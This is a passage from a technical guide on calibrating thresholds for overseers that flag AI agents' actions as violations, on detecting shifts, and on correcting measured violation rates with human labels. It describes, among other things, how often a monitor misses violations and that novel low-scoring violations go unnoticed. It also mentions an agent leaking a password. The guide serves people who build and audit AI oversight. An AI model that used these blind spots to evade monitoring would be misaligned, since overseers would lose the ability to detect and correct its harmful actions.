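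The developer can correct this by labeling a random sample of accepted actions, drawn with a known probability, and weighting each label by one divided by that probability. If the developer labels every rejected action and 5% of accepted ones, each label on an accepted action counts 20 times. The developer needs these weights to estimate hit rates, base rates and false omission rates.

Random samples of accepted actions are informative but slow. In the running case, 5% of the accepted actions is about 479 labels, which would contain about two violations. From those two, the developer could conclude only that the software had missed between about 5 and 144 violations. Sampling more heavily near the threshold helps the developer place it but hardly narrows this range, because 16 of the 42 missed violations score below 0.01. The developer therefore has to let the sample build up over weeks or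 label more actions.

### When to reset the threshold

Some changes are reason enough to check the threshold before they take effect, without any statistics: a new model version, a new prompt or answer format, a new tool for the agent, or a new language or group of users.

Unannounced changes have to be detected from the data, starting with the scores. If the base rate in the running case rose to 5%, rejections would go from 414 to about 631 in 10,000 actions, far more than chance would produce. But the same rise would occur if violations stayed at 1% and harmless actions began to look stranger. The software should reject more readily if violations have increased, and less readily if harmless actions only look stranger. Labeling a sample of 50 rejections would be enough to tell which has happened, because about 46% would be violations in the first case and about 9% in the second.

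A new kind of violation that gets low scores would not change the number of rejections. Only labels on accepted items can reveal it, and the alarm will come late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of human labels with labels from another model and allows for that model's mistakes. In one test, the true error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for human labels alone.

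Resetting the threshold at every small shift wastes labels and adds noise. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which concerns agents' tool calls, suggests measuring how far the current mix of cases has moved from the original, and resetting when the distance approaches the point at which the old threshold went over budget in tests. A developer who collects labels to measure a drop in accuracy could also use them to fit a new curve. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) argues that any rule based on such a drop has to beat refitting with those labels.

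The software needs a temporary threshold between an alarm and the reset. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) certifies one threshold on ordinary data and another on deliberately shifted data, then uses the more cautious of the two after an alarm. This is sensible when a person can review the extra cases. If extra caution means rejecting more actions outright, false rejects accumulate quickly, so the temporary threshold should have an end date.

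### Periodic resetting or continuous adjustment

A developer can reset the threshold at intervals, using recent labels, or let software adjust it a little after every outcome. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a simple rule of the second kind:

new caution = old caution + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last action was harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the step size. With a target of 0.5%, one accepted violation raises caution 199 times as much as one harmless outcome lowers it. Over a long run, the average loss can't settle above α as long as enough caution would prevent the harm. This holds even if the scores are miscalibrated or an adversary picks the cases and their order.

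However, the rule has to observe every loss. If people check 5% of accepted actions and the software counts the rest as harmless, the rule responds to only one accepted violation in 20. The true violation rate would then drift towards 20 times the target. In the running case, that is 10% of all actions, so the software would end up accepting everything. Updating only on the randomly checked actions avoids this bias but makes the adjustment very slow. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the rate can exceed the target in the week after a change.

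Brom compared both approaches on streams of 9,000 requests with a known change partway through. One set of streams introduced topics that the model, a version of Laya, had not been trained on. In another, two pairs of labels swapped meanings, and in a third, the language switched from Portuguese to English, which did not reduce accuracy. The target was again 95% accuracy among the answers accepted without review. Each wrong automatic action carried a penalty of 10, and each label a penalty of 1. People labelled every request that the software referred to them and a random 5% of the accepted answers.

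The table gives the average cost per request, followed by the share of 500-request windows after the change in which accuracy was below 95%.

| Policy | New topics | Swapped labels | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change anything | 0.92, 94% | 0.88, 96% | 0.43, 3% |
| Adjust the threshold continuously | 0.92, 94% | 0.88, 95% | 0.43, 3% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 0.72, 83% | 0.81, 62% | 0.47, 26% |
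| Reset in every window with Learn then Test | 0.67, 37% | 0.77, 21% | 0.41, 0% |

Adjusting the threshold continuously, with a method called adaptive conformal inference, performed almost the same as doing nothing. Resetting the threshold in every window did best of the four policies in all three cases, but it needed many more labels than Brom's retraining system (302 against 110 per 1,000 requests with new topics). Brom's system did not retrain until the random checks gave strong evidence. These checks supplied only about 25 labels per window, and the first retraining typically came 1,924 requests after new topics appeared. Even the best policy missed the target in more than a third of the windows with new topics, which suggests that a change this large requires a better model as well as a new threshold.

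The experiment also shows verification bias. Referred requests are harder than accepted ones, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate among accepted answers. Brom's system used only the random checks to detect problems, but it chose its new thresholds using a mixture of mostly referred requests. Weighting the labels by their chance of selection was one of the changes that fixed this step when labels had swapped meanings.

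Resetting the threshold periodically looks like the better default, but 500 cases is too short an interval when violations are rare. In the running example, a window of 500 actions contains about two accepted violations, and a 5% random check would find one roughly every ten windows. The interval between resets has to depend on how fast labelled violations accumulate. In the meantime, a developer can correct for the base rate, which requires only one number.

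### When outcomes never come to light

Sometimes nobody learns whether an accepted action was a violation. An agent may have leaked a password that no one has used yet, or the people who could judge the action may have no access to it. The developer can still control false alarms by setting the threshold from trusted acceptable cases alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) sets thresholds this way to detect failed agent sessions, and advises choosing the false-alarm rate based on how many alerts the staff can handle. The trusted cases have to be recent because they become outdated when the agent changes.

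Such a threshold doesn't limit misses, but planted violations can still give an estimate of the hit rate for the kinds of violation somebody thought to plant. The base rate then has to be guessed. In the running case, a guess within a factor of two is good enough. Assuming 1% when the true rate could be 0.01% or 10% would be worse, and a person should then probably review a sample of the accepted actions, even if that is awkward to arrange.

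Avoiding all assumptions requires people to check nearly every decision. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as a baseline. If people check each decision with probability 1 − α, the rate of unchecked errors can't exceed α on average, however bad the decisions are. For a limit of 5%, people would have to check 95% of decisions. Where even a few unseen violations would be intolerable, it is safer to remove the agent's ability to take the action than to keep adjusting a threshold that no evidence can test.

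## Report violation rates measured with the labels

At the best threshold in the running case, the software rejects 414 of the 10,000 actions, or 4.1%. That is about four times the true violation rate of 1%, so it should not be reported as the violation rate. The threshold is still right for single decisions, where a false accept is 20 times as bad as a false reject. But a count weights both errors equally, so it is accurate only when there are as many false accepts as false rejects.

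A threshold of about 0.16 would balance them here, but the loss would be higher and the count would be right only at this base rate. If violations rose to 5%, the same threshold would reject about 2.3%.

Rejection rates understate changes too. At the threshold of 0.048, a fivefold rise in violations, to 5%, increases rejections by only about half.

If the scores are calibrated, their average equals the expected share of violations, so estimating the rate doesn't require a threshold. With miscalibrated scores such as Jev's, this works only after recalibration.

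### Correcting the rejection rate

Write r for the share of actions the software rejects, b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. Rejections consist of caught violations and wrongly rejected acceptable actions:

r = b × H + (1 − b) × F

Solving for b gives the correction:

b = (r − F) / (H − F)

In the running example, the formula gives (0.0414 − 0.0360) / (0.579 − 0.036), which recovers the true violation rate of 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests.

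The corrected rate depends heavily on F when violations are rare. If the developer estimates F at 3.0% instead of 3.6%, the corrected rate is 2.1%, and an estimate of 4.2% makes it negative. With 1,000 labelled acceptable actions, the estimate of F is typically off by about this much, 0.6 percentage points. The hit rate matters much less, so estimating H at 65% instead of 58% changes the corrected rate only to 0.9%.

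### Confidence intervals and labelling effort

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language-model judges and add a confidence interval. Their judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same. With n judged items, m₀ labelled acceptable items and m₁ labelled violations, the standard error of b is:

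√( r(1 − r)/n + (1 − b)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + b² × H(1 − H)/m₁ ) / (H − F)

The first term is chance variation in the judged items and the other two come from the labelled set, so an interval that uses only the first term is too narrow. Before applying the formula, Lee and colleagues add one hit and one miss to the labelled violations, and one error and one correct verdict to the labelled acceptable items. They also add about two of each verdict to the judged items, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

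If the developer in the running case labels 1,000 acceptable actions and 100 violations, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 3.1%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from F, so judging more actions would hardly narrow the interval.

The labels should therefore go mostly to acceptable actions. The interval is shortest when

m₀ / m₁ = ((1 − b)/b) × √( F(1 − F) / (H(1 − H)) )

which in the running case means about 37 acceptable actions for each violation. Lee and colleagues simplify this ratio by assuming that the judge is nearly always right on both kinds of item, and they suggest estimating its error rates from a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. For this overseer, which misses 42% of violations, the simplified rule gives about 7 to 1. A developer with rare violations should use the full expression and a larger pilot, because ten acceptable actions say very little about a false-alarm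 rate of 3.6%.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Its raw verdicts overstated true accuracies below 75% and understated those above. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few accuracies. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the correction reduced the bias in all six models' win rates, and the intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate similar models.

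### When to use human labels directly

A developer who can get labels could also estimate the violation rate from a labeled random sample, without the overseer. Lee and colleagues work out when this is better, assuming the judge is equally accurate on violations and non-violations and has unlimited items to judge. A judge that is right less than about 85% of the time never beats using the same number of human labels directly. A judge that is right 90% of the time beats them only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 1%, a judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time to beat them.

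The running case is far from that. Labelling 1,100 random actions and ignoring the overseer would give an interval of about 0.6% to 1.8%, less than half as wide as the corrected one. H and F don't depend on the mix of actions in the labelled set, so the correction is more attractive when that mix differs from the stream's, for example because the developer added violations.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. It starts with the share of violations in a random labelled sample and adjusts it for how the overseer's verdicts on that sample differ from those on the whole stream:

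estimate = labelled rate + λ × (rejection rate in the stream − rejection rate in the labelled sample)

The PPI++ version sets the weight λ to minimise the variance. If the overseer is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with other models in Chatbot Arena, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons and two language models as judges. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which are almost useless for estimating a win rate. The correction divides by H − F, which was only 0.14 to 0.46 for these judges, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. The PPI++ intervals were also no narrower than those expected without a judge, since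 the 40 to 50 labelled comparisons in each set would alone give an interval about 0.25 wide.

In the running case, PPI++ with accept and reject labels would reduce the variance of the violation rate estimate from 1,000 random human labels by about 7%. Chen, Lu and colleagues also describe a version for continuous scores, which fits the violation frequency at each score and would reduce the variance by about 16%. Both figures assume a large unlabelled stream.

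The overseer helps much more if the developer also uses its scores to choose which actions people label. Suppose the chance of selecting an action is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its sound score, and the developer weights the labels to correct for the unequal chances. The 1,000 labels would then estimate the violation rate about as precisely as 2,700 labels on randomly chosen actions.

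### Comparing two AI systems

Reports often compare systems by giving each one's outputs to the same overseer. This can be unfair even when the overseer is equally accurate on every system, because it may make different errors on each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example with two equally safe systems, where half of the attacks on each succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. One system appears to have an attack success rate of 46% and the other 60%. These figures imply that the judge's hit and false-alarm rates are 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second.

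The ranking can also reverse and may depend on the threshold. System A is the agent in the running case. System B commits twice as many violations, but its acceptable actions look slightly less suspicious, with a mean evidence of −0.25 instead of 0.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 1% | 2% |
| Rejected at a threshold of 0.048 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Rejected at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
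| Corrected at 0.048 with its own H and F | 1% | 2% |
| Corrected at 0.048 with A's H and F | 1% | −0.8% |

B looks safer than A at the threshold that suits single decisions, but less safe at 0.5. Correcting both systems with A's error rates makes the comparison worse. When violations are rare, as they are here, a difference of one percentage point in F shifts the corrected rate by about 1.8 points, which is more than A's whole violation rate.

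*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. It approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The table gives estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

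| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for both models | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, and it overestimated the size. A second judge produced the same pattern. The errors may be partly due to the judge and the labels measuring slightly different things, since a model can reach the right answer through weak reasoning.

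Testing whether the error rates differ significantly isn't a sufficient safeguard. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and their H − F values did not differ significantly. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Orders that depend on the wording or the threshold

Changing the overseer's prompt can shift its criterion, and therefore the measured violation rates, even when the systems stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. The same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled them under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. Most of the variation came from rewording rather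 than from the two deliberate changes, judging claim by claim and giving the judge an expert persona.

The order of the models in the middle depended on the prompt. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some prompts and safer under others, while DeepSeek V3 always had the highest violation rate. In about half of the resampled sets of requests, the prompt also changed whether MiniMax M2 ranked as safer than GPT-4.1, although Zhang describes MiniMax M2's place as the safest model as stable. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt was most accurate.

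Other evaluations range from very fragile to fairly stable. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ranked three small open models on the XSTest benchmark in all six possible orders by changing only the evaluation settings. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), replacing the judge changed scores by about one percentage point on average and reordered only three models, which were nearly tied. Small differences between systems need more evidence than large ones, which often remain when the judge or prompt changes.

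A developer who has kept the scores can easily report results at many thresholds. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), for example, measured how often repeated runs gave the same CV a different label, and recalculated the rate at every cut-off from 5 to 95 on a 100-point scale. GPT-6 Luna was the least consistent model at all 91 cut-offs. Jev was the most consistent commercial model at every cut-off from 22 to 73 but not at every cut-off outside that range, which a table for the single cut-off of 50 would not have shown.

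### What early labels throw away

In the running case, converting scores to labels at a threshold of 0.048 lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.77, because all rejected actions become tied. At a threshold of 0.5, AUROC falls to 0.55. The software makes the same decisions as before, but nobody can use the labels to rank the actions or move the threshold.

Guo and colleagues measured this loss on their alignment-failure benchmarks. They asked Jev to choose between yes, no and undetermined, and also to rate each item on three levels. Keeping only the top answer instead of the probabilities lowered AUROC by 0.084 on average for the first format and 0.079 for the second. AUROC fell on 28 and 29 of the 31 benchmarks, respectively. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 changed by less than 0.01 on average, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the loss.

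The damage grows when a rubric combines several early labels. Suppose an overseer checks three independent ways an action could be a violation and gives each a probability of 0.4. The probability of at least one violation is 0.78, but a rubric that thresholds each answer at 0.5 records "no" three times and accepts the action.

This probably explains why Guo and colleagues' thresholded rubrics usually did worse than one direct question. Splitting the question doesn't seem to be the cause. They found a median AUROC difference of zero between the best strategies with several questions and the best with one, and combinations that kept the probabilities were the best strategy on some benchmarks.

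### What to store and disclose

When the software has to act or assign an item to a category, it should store the score next to the label, which takes almost no space and lets others recalculate the results at another threshold. Otherwise, it can store only the score.

A published violation rate should come with the overseer's version, exact prompt and threshold. The report should state whether the rate is raw or corrected, how many human labels support it, and the hit and false-alarm rates for each system compared, with intervals. Fiedler recommends stating which sources of random variation the intervals cover and whether the systems shared one set of labels. For the running example, an entry might read: "4.1% rejected at 0.048; corrected rate 1.0%, 95% interval 0 to 3.1%, from 1,000 labelled acceptable actions and 100 labelled violations."

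An interval that wide can't show that a system is safer than one with a 2% violation rate. If the order of two systems changes with the threshold or prompt, and human labels from both can't settle which is safer, the report should leave them unranked.
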